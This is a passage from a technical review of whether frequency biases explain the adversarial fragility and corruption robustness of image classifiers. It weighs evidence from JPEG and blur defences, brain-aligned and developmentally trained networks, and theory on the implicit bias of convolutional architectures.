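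Only part of this improvement came from the waves themselves. With a ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by only 0.4 points when the network processed the altered images in the same way as ordinary ones, and by 3.0 points when it processed them separately. Processing them separately also doubles the computation, so a fair control would use the same extra computation to train on a second set of ordinary images.

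Vaish and colleagues draw the waves they call "adversarial" at random, without optimising them against the network. Xiong and colleagues recommend training on data with a diverse range of frequencies to protect against adversarial examples. The wave experiments support that advice for corruptions but do not test it against an attacker who can search for the network's remaining weaknesses.

### Does adversarial training widen the recognition channel?

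Adversarial training moves a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found this using both heat maps and attacks. PGD perturbations against their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a roughly uniform spectrum, while those against the adversarially trained network had a spectrum like that of photographs. But Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training widens the recognition channel, the band of frequencies in which noise impairs recognition.

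The two results can both be true if the channel widens at its low-frequency end. The tests also differ in contrast, with full-contrast images used for the heat maps and low-contrast images for the channel test.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) argue that low contrast puts adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage in the channel test. These networks do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise, so they start closer to the 50% threshold, which can make their channels look wide.

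They therefore divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. They also used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the whole validation set. In their tests of 48 ResNet-50s, the adversarially trained networks clustered among those with the narrowest channels, and narrower channels went with greater adversarial robustness. (One summary sentence in the paper gives the opposite relationship, but it does not fit their description of the clustering.)

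This suggests that much of the apparent widening came from poor performance on low-contrast images. The evidence is not conclusive, because Subramanian and colleagues found similar channels when they adjusted for starting accuracy in some of their networks. There is better evidence that sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies, because the shift appears in both heat maps and attack spectra.

### Do frequency biases predict how well a network generalises?

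Gavrikov and Keuper mainly asked whether such measurements predict performance in general. They compared 48 networks that had the same architecture and no outside training data, but whose training methods varied widely. The tests covered ordinary photographs, corrupted and unusually difficult photographs, sketches and other artistic versions of objects, and adversarial attacks.

"Low-frequency bias" is a network's accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by its clean accuracy, averaged over filters that keep the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum. "High-frequency bias" is the equivalent for high-pass filters. Both are closer to measures of reliance than of sensitivity, although the unfamiliar look of filtered images can distort them.

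Across all the networks, those with a stronger low-frequency bias tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks, but this bias had no meaningful correlation with the other kinds of performance. Networks with a stronger high-frequency bias tended to perform better on everything except adversarial attacks, where they tended to do worse. The benefit levelled off or reversed after a certain point, and even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised an average of only 9% of images from high frequencies alone.

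In these results, networks with some ability to use fine detail tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and sketches as well as on ordinary photographs, so fine detail does not seem simply harmful. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that the networks may have learned patterns peculiar to these datasets, though they think so many different tests are unlikely to share the same patterns.

Shape bias was no better as a general predictor. Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, those that balanced shape and texture did best on sketches and under attack. Shape bias was correlated with low-frequency bias (0.66), but the two were distinct. A network trained on stylised pictures had a stronger shape bias than the baseline network (0.81 versus 0.21) but a weaker low-frequency bias (0.56 versus 0.63).

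Correlations in such a collection can be misleading, because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest in many ways. Several trends changed or disappeared when the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Among the adversarially trained networks, for example, those with a stronger low-frequency bias were less accurate on both clean and corrupted images, and beyond some point a stronger bias was also associated with lower adversarial robustness. A single frequency measurement is therefore not enough to predict how robust a network will be.

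### Corruption benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent models score much better on the older corruption tests. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, which learned from images without labels, had an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, the lowest of the models compared. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1.

Such scores have become difficult to interpret because a high score may reflect familiarity with the corruption. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen noise, blur, bad weather and compression, and they found close matches to ImageNet-C's corruptions in one such collection. Mintun and colleagues made a similar criticism of data augmentation in 2021, arguing that some methods worked because they resembled the test corruptions.

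LAION-C replaces the old corruptions with six artificial ones that are unlikely to occur on the web. One displaces strips of the image and shifts its colours ("glitched"), another covers it in small patches of other pictures ("stickers"), and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen people classified the images into 16 categories after viewing each for 2.5 seconds.

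| Observer | All six corruptions | Glitched | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

The best models thus outperformed people overall. The checkerboard pattern greatly impaired both people and the ResNet-50 but barely affected EVA-G. Its grid has 14 squares on each side, so its strongest waves are coarse, with only 7 cycles in each direction. EVA-G and the ResNet-50 differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the difference.

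Better accuracy did not make the models' mistakes much more like people's. Li and colleagues found error consistency with people of about 0.15 to 0.45, similar to earlier results for older models. They suggest that models do well on the stickers partly by using small areas of background that remain visible.

Noise remains a weak point in more recent work. *SwordBench* (2026) tested 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C and found that only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently reduced accuracy across models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a simple classifier using the features of a 307-million-parameter vision transformer scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10, 90.2% on a lowered-contrast dataset and 74.5% on one with speckle noise.

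*Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, that process fewer image patches to save computation. At the highest severity, both scored lower with blue noise, which is strongest at high frequencies, than with brownish noise, which is strongest at low ones. DeiT-S scored 50% with blue noise and 66% with brownish noise, while ViT-S scored 53% and 60%. Equal severity levels do not guarantee equal amounts of noise, so the scores alone cannot show that the models are more sensitive to high frequencies.

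## Whether less reliance on high frequencies makes a model robust

Premise 5 is that a model that no longer relied on fine detail would be robust. This is a causal claim, so correlations like those Gavrikov and Keuper found cannot settle it. A better test is to reduce a network's use of fine detail directly and then attack the altered network.

### Blur and JPEG compression

The simplest intervention is to filter each image before the network receives it. JPEG compression does this by cutting the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expressing each block as a sum of cosine waves, and rounding each wave's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are larger for fine waves, so faint detail usually rounds to zero.

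*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG compression as a defence because adversarial perturbations are often invisible to people, and JPEG is good at discarding what people do not see. The defence worked against two early attacks. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) had already found that compression often restored the right label after a small single-step attack but failed as the perturbation grew. *Shield* (2018) made the defence harder to predict by choosing one of four compression levels at random for each block of the image.

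Perturbations computed for the unprotected network are an easy test of a defence such as JPEG compression, because they don't take the defence into account. *Feature Distillation* (2018) points out that the designers of one JPEG defence had not tried adaptive attacks, which do. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), other researchers had by then produced adversarial examples that still work after JPEG compression. The survey adds that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

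A perturbation can survive compression because of rounding. Compression erases a small change to a wave's strength if the strength stays within the same rounding interval, but enlarges the change to a full step if the strength crosses a boundary. An attacker who knows the steps can look for waves already close to a boundary. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which stops a naive gradient attack, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation of rounding when computing the gradient. A defence that only hides the gradient is said to mask it, and may leave the network as fragile as before.

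Blur is even easier to attack because it is a linear operation. If B is the blur and f the network, the chain rule gives the attacker

$$\nabla_x L(f(Bx),y)=B^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=Bx}$$

This is the network's gradient blurred in the same way, so the attack automatically makes most of its changes at low frequencies, which the blur lets through.

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* reports that networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 images became less sensitive to high-frequency waves. As the filter became stricter, perturbations made for an ordinary network fooled them less often. But when the researchers directly attacked a network trained on waves of up to 6 cycles, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies and still fooled it.

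### Changing the network

Wang and colleagues used their explanation of adversarial examples to design a defence. They smoothed the first-layer filters, or kernels, of a trained network, because a kernel whose neighbouring weights are similar weakens high frequencies. To do this, they added to each weight a fraction ρ of its eight neighbours, without any retraining:

$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)}w_{h,k}$$

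The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ρ = 1. The attack is PGD, with limits converted to steps of 1/255.

| Network | Clean images | Limit of 8 steps | 15 steps | 23 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

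The rise from 0.3% to 8.6% is a weak defence, because a program that answered "cat" to every picture would score 10% under any attack. The smoothed network's accuracy also hardly fell as the limit tripled, which is suspicious because a larger limit gives the attacker more options. The attack may have failed to find perturbations that would have worked. Smoothing made the adversarially trained network less accurate at the limit used in its training, and helped only against larger perturbations.

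The method is also a poor test of premise 5. With ρ = 1, it makes the weights of a flat kernel nine times larger, so it changes the strength of the signals inside the network as well as their frequencies. Wang and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust.

Training offers a gentler intervention. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* penalised networks whenever their output for a whole image x differed from their output for a filtered version:

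$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x^{\text{low}})\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f(x^{\text{high}})\rVert^2$$

The table shows the best accuracy across the cutoffs the researchers tried, under PGD with a limit of 0.03, or about 8 steps. Small ImageNet is a ten-class set of 224-pixel photographs.

| Dataset | Low-pass penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41% | 30% |
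| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The low-pass penalty helped only on SVHN, where coarse structure carries most of the information, although premise 5 predicts that it should help on every dataset. On the photographs, the network became robust only when the researchers also required it to give the same answer from fine detail. In the best setting for each dataset, the low-pass and high-pass images shared a middle band of frequencies, so a network could have satisfied both penalties by relying on that band.

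Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the spectrum of the network's input gradient instead. If M₁ to M_l are the magnitudes of the gradient's waves from coarsest to finest, their low-frequency score for one row or column is

$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. Training rewards a high score. The exponents add up to zero, so, as with Krishnamachari and colleagues' penalty, a network can improve its score without becoming less sensitive overall.

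The results on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean images | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with frequency penalty | 93.1% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Single-step adversarial | 84.8% | 85.1% | 0.01% |
| Single-step adversarial, with frequency penalty | 79.9% | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Single-step adversarial, with GradAlign | 80.1% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
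| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 54.0% | 49.6% |

The penalty alone gave no protection, though it clearly changed the network. Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 49% to 54%, and accuracy on low-contrast images fell slightly. Chan and colleagues take the lack of protection to mean that strong adversarial examples are more than high-frequency noise.

The frequency penalty may have produced the jump from 0.01% to 46.3% by stabilising the training, which would make the jump weaker evidence for premise 5 than it looks. Single-step adversarial training can collapse, leaving a network that resists the single-step attack but not stronger ones. The 85.1% and 0.01% in the third row show such a collapse. GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in similar directions at nearby points, prevented collapse just as well without targeting any frequency.

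### Evidence that robust models prefer low frequencies

The best case for premise 5 is in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023). The study began with two networks trained on brain recordings as well as labels. One, a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, also learned to match how similarly the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice represents pairs of images. The other, a VGG-19 trained on small greyscale ImageNet pictures, also learned to predict the responses of monkey V1.

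For each image, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label, and found the frequency below which half of the change's power lay. They also made hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another, and moved the boundary frequency between the two until the network was equally likely to give either label. The boundary at that point, the "reversal frequency", comes closer to measuring reliance than the first measure does, because both parts of a hybrid come from real pictures. A low value means a little coarse structure is enough to outweigh the fine detail.

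| Network | Mean smallest perturbation (steps of 1/255) | Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) | Reversal frequency (cycles per pixel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.442 | 0.264 |
| With mouse data | 3.09 | 0.316 | 0.186 |
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 1.93 | 0.316 | 0.213 |
| With monkey data | 2.64 | 0.306 | 0.188 |

White noise would have a half-power frequency of 0.40. The mouse data therefore moved the perturbations from finer than white noise to coarser, and more than doubled their required size. The monkey data increased the required size by 37% but barely changed the spectrum. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 encodes other robust features besides coarse ones. They also calculate that mouse V1 neurons preferred about 2.7 cycles per image in the two experiments, and monkey V1 neurons about 16.3. This difference would explain why the mouse data affected frequency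 more.

The same pattern held for robust CIFAR-10 networks that had never used brain data. Seven adversarially trained networks and two trained to withstand corruptions all had lower half-power and reversal frequencies than ordinary networks. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* similarly reports that units inside robust models preferred spatial frequencies more like those of monkey V1 neurons.

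To test whether the preference causes the robustness, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The blur had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude of waves of 4 cycles per image and leaves 6% of the amplitude at 8 cycles. The network still classified about 90% of clean images correctly, and it became more robust to both attacks and corruptions. The attacks could use the gradient through the blur, so the kind of gradient masking that JPEG compression causes does not explain the gain. They also avoided defences that add randomness, because the apparent robustness of such defences often disappears when the attacker averages over the random choices.

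In principle, a network could undo the blur. If the blur multiplies a wave by b, a linear classifier can multiply its weight for that wave by 1/b and have exactly the same weaknesses as it would without the blur. Weight decay discourages this because it shrinks the weights on faint waves the most. Blurring throughout training can therefore reduce fragility where adding the blur after training would not, though the benefit depends on how the network learns.

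The perturbations in this study are small, which helps reconcile its results with the zeros in the earlier tables. A network that needs a change of 3 steps instead of 1.3 is more robust, but an attacker allowed 8 steps will still succeed on almost every image. With standard deviations between 1 and 3 pixels, too much blur also reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The amount of blur predicted the behaviour of other robust models less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features of larger photographs are not low-frequency.

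### Simulated infant vision

Babies see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images at first. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on photographs altered to imitate vision from birth to the age of 25. Blur stood for poor acuity, and a gradual change from grey to full colour stood for developing colour vision. For contrast sensitivity, they deleted every wave whose power fell below a threshold that declined with simulated age t:

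$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,1)}$$

P_max is the power of the image's strongest wave, C_t is human peak contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings. The threshold is the same at every frequency. It removes most fine waves, because they are usually weak in photographs, but it keeps strong fine waves and removes weak coarse ones.

Lu and colleagues then trained networks on each part of the treatment separately. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. Blur alone raised this to 0.41, contrast thresholds alone to 0.73, and the full treatment to 0.85. Contrast thresholds alone also protected better against attacks than blur or colour alone. If the main benefit came from relying on coarse structure, blur should have helped more. The result fits the earlier suggestion that fine detail is fragile mainly because it tends to be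 faint.

Under PGD, the full treatment raised accuracy from 11% to 39%. But the largest perturbation was 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 1/31 of the usual limit of 8 brightness steps. That is about a quarter of one step, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The results show that the treatment helps against tiny perturbations, but not whether it would withstand a standard attack. Adversarially trained networks also resisted the gradient attacks well, while the developmental networks did better with random noise.

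### Models aligned with human brain activity

Shao and colleagues tested the causal claim most directly. They started from ResNet-18 networks that an earlier project had trained on 50 ImageNet classes while aligning their last internal layer with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each of the seven versions was aligned with a different visual area, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO). Versions aligned with areas higher in the visual hierarchy were more robust. Control networks aligned with random signals, or with brain responses to the wrong images, did not show the same gains.

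The researchers measured each network's attack spectrum as described earlier. For each frequency band, they then calculated the change in its share of the power relative to an unguided network, and correlated that change with the gain in robustness.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
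| 56–112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 is very high, but it comes from only about ten networks, seven of which already formed a rough order from early to late visual areas. Anything else that changed steadily along that order would correlate just as well. The shares also add up to 100%, so if the finest band's share falls, the share of at least one other band must rise.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to favour chosen bands. They did this by scrambling the phases of the waves in all the other bands. Edges and shapes exist only where the crests of many waves line up, so a fully scrambled photograph looks like cloudy noise with the original spectrum. To protect one band, they used a mask M that was 1 inside it and fell towards 0 outside, and blended the original phase φ with a random phase φ_r:

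$$\phi'=\angle\left(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

In each condition with a single fixed mask, 30% of the training images had this treatment in the weaker version and 50% in the stronger version. All test images were intact. Scrambling a band discourages its use more than filtering does. A filtered image has nothing in the band, so the network can still use that band in the intact images. A scrambled image has plenty of energy there but no useful structure, so relying on the band leads to mistakes.

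The researchers trained five networks from scratch for each condition and attacked them with limits from 1/255 to 7/255. The results were:

- Protecting the human channel lowered robustness, and the stronger version lowered it further.
- Protecting only frequencies below 3.5 cycles, or the ranges that two kinds of Gaussian blur would keep, left robustness about the same or slightly higher.
- Protecting the human channel in some images and the lowest frequencies in others gave attack spectra closer to those of the brain-guided networks, but lower robustness than ordinary training.
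- Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced it more.

The paper is not quite consistent about the second result, because its methods section states that no frequency-trained network was more robust than the baseline. The formula for the human-channel mask, taken literally, also centres the mask on 22.6 cycles per image, not 39.6. This may be an error only in the text, since the measured attack spectra did rise in the intended band.

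In a separate comparison, the low-frequency networks were trained by the same procedure as the brain-guided ones, starting from pretrained weights. Training on low frequencies shifted the attack spectrum two to four times as far as brain guidance did. Yet the network that favoured frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any of the brain-guided ones. The best low-frequency network only matched the one guided by the lateral occipital area, whose spectrum had barely shifted. If the shift in frequency caused the robustness, the low-frequency networks should have gained more of it than the brain-guided ones.

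Shao and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. The views of one object form a cloud of points in a network's internal space. If these clouds are compact and easy to separate, a small change to an image is less likely to move its point into the wrong cloud. The earlier project found that brain guidance made the clouds more compact and separable, and that copying only the coarse layout of the brain's representation produced similar gains in robustness. On this account, a network comes to favour coarse structure as a by-product, because that structure stays stable across views of an object.

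To check this, they measured whether pairs of images that produced very different responses in the brain also did so in the networks. Most frequency-trained networks matched the brain no better than the baseline did. This fits the geometric account but does not establish it, because no experiment changed the geometry while holding the frequency preference fixed.

### Replies open to a defender of the frequency account

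The human-channel result is weaker evidence against premise 5 than it seems. The band from 28 to 56 cycles is fairly fine detail, so if premise 5 is right, a network pushed towards it should become more fragile, as it did. On that premise, scrambling the coarsest waves should also do more harm than scrambling this band. The experiment counts against the separate idea that networks become robust by using the same frequencies as people, but even that is uncertain, because the later estimate of the human channel was at least an octave lower.

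A defender can also object that altering the training images is an imprecise way to change what a network relies on. At least half of the images in most conditions were intact, and a network can learn one strategy for scrambled images and another for whole ones, as Jo and Bengio's networks adapted to several kinds of filtered image at once. Shao and colleagues partly answer this objection by attacking intact images and finding that the attack spectra shifted there too. But an attack spectrum measures only relative sensitivity, so the shift does not prove that the networks became less sensitive to fine detail. Nobody removed the fine detail from test images to check whether these networks had stopped depending on it.

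Shao and colleagues also concede that the brain's frequency preferences may come from its wiring rather than from the images it learns from. If so, building a filter into the network might succeed where altering the training images fails, as Li and colleagues' blur layer did. Shao and colleagues caution that such a layer also changes the gradients used for learning and for attacks, so its benefit may not come from the frequencies themselves.

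These replies are consistent with a modest version of premise 5, in which relying less on faint, fine patterns somewhat increases the size of the smallest successful attack. They do not support the version that early defences relied on, because CIFAR-10 networks trained to give the same answer without fine detail still had zero accuracy against attacks at the usual limit of 8 steps.

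## Why networks learn high-frequency features

Researchers have found evidence for two explanations of why networks are sensitive to fine detail, the images they learn from and the design of convolutional networks. Changing the images should remove the sensitivity if they cause it, but may not if the design does.

### Spectral bias concerns a different kind of frequency

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions first. It concerns how a network's output varies with its input, not how pixel values vary across an image, so it does not imply that networks neglect fine detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of a single input number. The network learned the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast ones were up to ten times stronger.

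A smooth function can depend entirely on fine detail. One example is

$$f(x)=\sum_{m,n}(-1)^{m+n}\,x(m,n)$$

which adds up the pixels with alternating signs, like the squares of a chessboard. It is linear, so it never oscillates, but it responds only to the finest diagonal wave in the image. Conversely, the sine of 1,000 times the average brightness oscillates wildly and ignores all detail.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) later explained spectral bias in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* by proving that very large networks learn different components of a function at different speeds. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the theory to networks with convolutional layers and shortcut connections. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured the bias in real image classifiers. They treated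 image frequency as separate from the frequency of the learned function, but found that the low frequencies common in photographs affect the bias.

Networks often do learn coarse image structure first, but there is a simpler possible reason. If a linear model learns by gradient descent from uncorrelated waves, the weight on each wave approaches its final value w* as

$$w(t)=w^*\left(1-e^{-\eta\tau t}\right)$$

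where η is the learning rate and τ is the wave's variance in the training images. With a 1/f² spectrum, a wave of four times the frequency takes 16 times as long to learn. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, saw a similar order when they attacked a ResNet-18 at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10. The perturbations were large and coarse at first, then became smaller and finer. They relate this to spectral bias, but the differences in variance could produce it alone.

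### Convolution and sparse spectra

Ortega Caro and colleagues' main argument is about architecture and starts from a theorem about linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights β, however many layers it has. Both convolutional networks and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, can produce any β. Many choices of β may classify the training images perfectly, and the architecture affects which one gradient descent finds.

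Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with L − 1 convolutional layers, whose filters are as wide as the image, and one fully connected layer. They showed that training leads towards a solution of

$$\min_\beta\ \lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for every training image } x_n$$

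where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, yₙ is the label (+1 or −1), and ‖z‖ₚ = (Σ|z_d|ᵖ)^{1/p}. For a fully connected network, the quantity to minimise is the ordinary length of β, whatever the depth.

The formula follows from how convolutions combine. Each convolution multiplies each wave by a separate factor, so the network's weight on wave d is a product of L factors, one per layer. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For a product of size |β̂_d|, the sum of the squared factors is smallest when all L factors are equal in size, which gives L|β̂_d|^{2/L}. Suppose β has a total energy of 1. With two layers, the sum over all waves is 2 if the energy is all in one wave and 20 if it is spread evenly over 100 waves. With four layers, the sums are 4 and 126. Convolutional networks of this kind therefore tend to learn sparse spectra, which use only a few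 waves, and the tendency grows with depth.

The theorem assumes that a linear classifier can separate the training classes, that the loss falls to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For networks with more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the minimum. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, later removed some of the convergence assumptions.

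A sparse solution need not be high-frequency. For a two-layer network with one training image, the minimum puts all the weight on that image's strongest wave, which in a photograph is almost always a low-frequency one.

### Narrow filters

In practice, convolutional networks use filters only a few pixels wide. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a small region must spread over a wide range of frequencies. Unlike a filter as wide as the image, a three-pixel filter cannot pass one wave and block all the others. For example, a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ passes half the amplitude of a wave of 8 cycles across a 32-pixel image, and 15% at 12 cycles. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that this spreading leads networks to learn high-frequency features, which attackers exploit.

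They compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10:

- fully connected networks;
- convolutional networks with full-width filters;
- convolutional networks with narrow, or local, filters;
- locally connected networks, which also have narrow filters but learn separate weights for each position in the image.

Adversarial perturbations had the most high-frequency content for local convolutional networks, especially those with more layers. Perturbations for locally connected networks had less, so narrow filters are not enough by themselves to produce this effect, and the network must also apply the same filter at every position in the image. In tests of filter widths from 3 to 32 pixels, narrower filters gave learned weights with a larger share of their energy at high frequencies.

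In one experiment, researchers added a faint pattern to every training and test image. They used a different pattern for each class and confined it to one band of frequencies. A network that found the pattern could label the images almost perfectly. Without it, most of the linear networks scored about 41%. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Middle | High |
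|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Local convolution | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The fully connected and full-width networks did not use the high-frequency pattern, although every image contained it and the networks could have represented a classifier that used it. The local convolutional network used it almost every time. Depth also mattered, since a local network with one hidden layer scored only 53.6%.

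The results for different bands are hard to compare because the high-frequency pattern was 1,000 times weaker than the low-frequency one and 100 times weaker than the middle one. Ortega Caro and colleagues chose these strengths to match the signal-to-noise ratios, but in an image with a 1/f² spectrum, the waves in the high band are only about six times weaker than those in the low band. If the reported strengths are right, the local network learned a much fainter pattern at high frequencies than at middle ones, which would be good evidence that it favours fine detail rather than just using a broad range of frequencies.

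### How far the proof reaches

Ortega Caro and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if each filter's energy is concentrated in a smaller region, the combined filter has more of its energy at high frequencies. The proof has several gaps. It starts from a version of the uncertainty principle,

$$\lVert w\rVert_{\text{outside }S}+\lVert\hat w\rVert_{\text{outside }\Omega}\ \ge\ C\,\lVert w\rVert$$

where w is a filter, S a small region of the image, Ω a band of low frequencies and C a constant. The proof treats this as a trade-off in which lowering the first term must raise the second. But the inequality only sets a minimum for their sum, so both can fall together, for example when a narrow blur replaces a wide high-pass filter. A similar inequality holds if Ω is a band of high frequencies, and the same reasoning would then show that narrow filters favour low ones. The uncertainty principle implies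 only that narrow filters have broad spectra. Broad spectra can look high-frequency, as that of white noise does.

The step from one filter to several is also wrong. According to the proof, a stack's share of low-frequency energy is at most the product of the individual filters' shares. Stacking two of the blurs described above gives a counterexample. In one dimension, a single blur has 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range, so the inequality would limit a stack of two to 85%. The stack actually has 98.5%, because blurring twice removes more fine detail than blurring once.

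The theorem also leaves out the final fully connected layer, which can strengthen or weaken any wave, and the training images. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, include the final layer and give exact results for two-layer linear networks with single-channel inputs. Filters one pixel wide create no preference among frequencies. For filters two pixels wide and a single output channel, the cost of a classifier β on a one-dimensional image of D pixels is

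$$2\sqrt D\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_d\frac{|\hat\beta_d|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi d/D)}}$$

This penalty is smaller for low frequencies if α is positive and for high frequencies if α is negative. The training data determine the sign of α. With a single training image, minimising this penalty gives a positive α when neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, as they are in photographs. A narrow filter then creates a bias towards coarse structure.

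The known theory therefore does not explain Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments, though this does not invalidate their results. Their linear networks may not have met the theory's conditions. The theory assumes that the network separates the training classes, and it describes the limit of very long training. Networks that classify only 41% of test images correctly have probably not separated the training classes. The learned weights also suggest that the theory does not explain the results. The full-width network had a sparser spectrum than the fully connected one, as predicted, but the local network's spectrum was less sparse than either.

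### Changing the architecture does not remove the vulnerability

Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and exchange information between them, mostly without convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at a similar accuracy. Perturbations for the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet. Smaller patches made the perturbations finer, which is consistent with the results on filter width.

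The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a kind of convolution. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to still lower frequencies. This is fairly direct evidence that shared local filters affect the frequencies of the perturbations, because the rest of the design stayed the same.

But projected gradient descent with the usual limit of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer. So the architecture changed which frequencies the attacks used but did not protect the networks, contrary to premise 5. However, the attack defeated nearly every network completely, so it could hide smaller differences in robustness.

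### Margins follow the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, argue that a network becomes sensitive to the frequencies that distinguish the classes in its training images. They measured the margin in each frequency band S, which is the size of the smallest change within that band that alters the label:

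$$\text{margin}_S(x)=\min_{\delta\in S}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\delta)\ne F(x)$$

F(x) is the predicted label, and a small margin means high sensitivity.

The first test of the idea used artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which differed between the classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that dimension and 102 in a set of three irrelevant directions. On real images, networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which fits the finding that attack spectra depend on the dataset.

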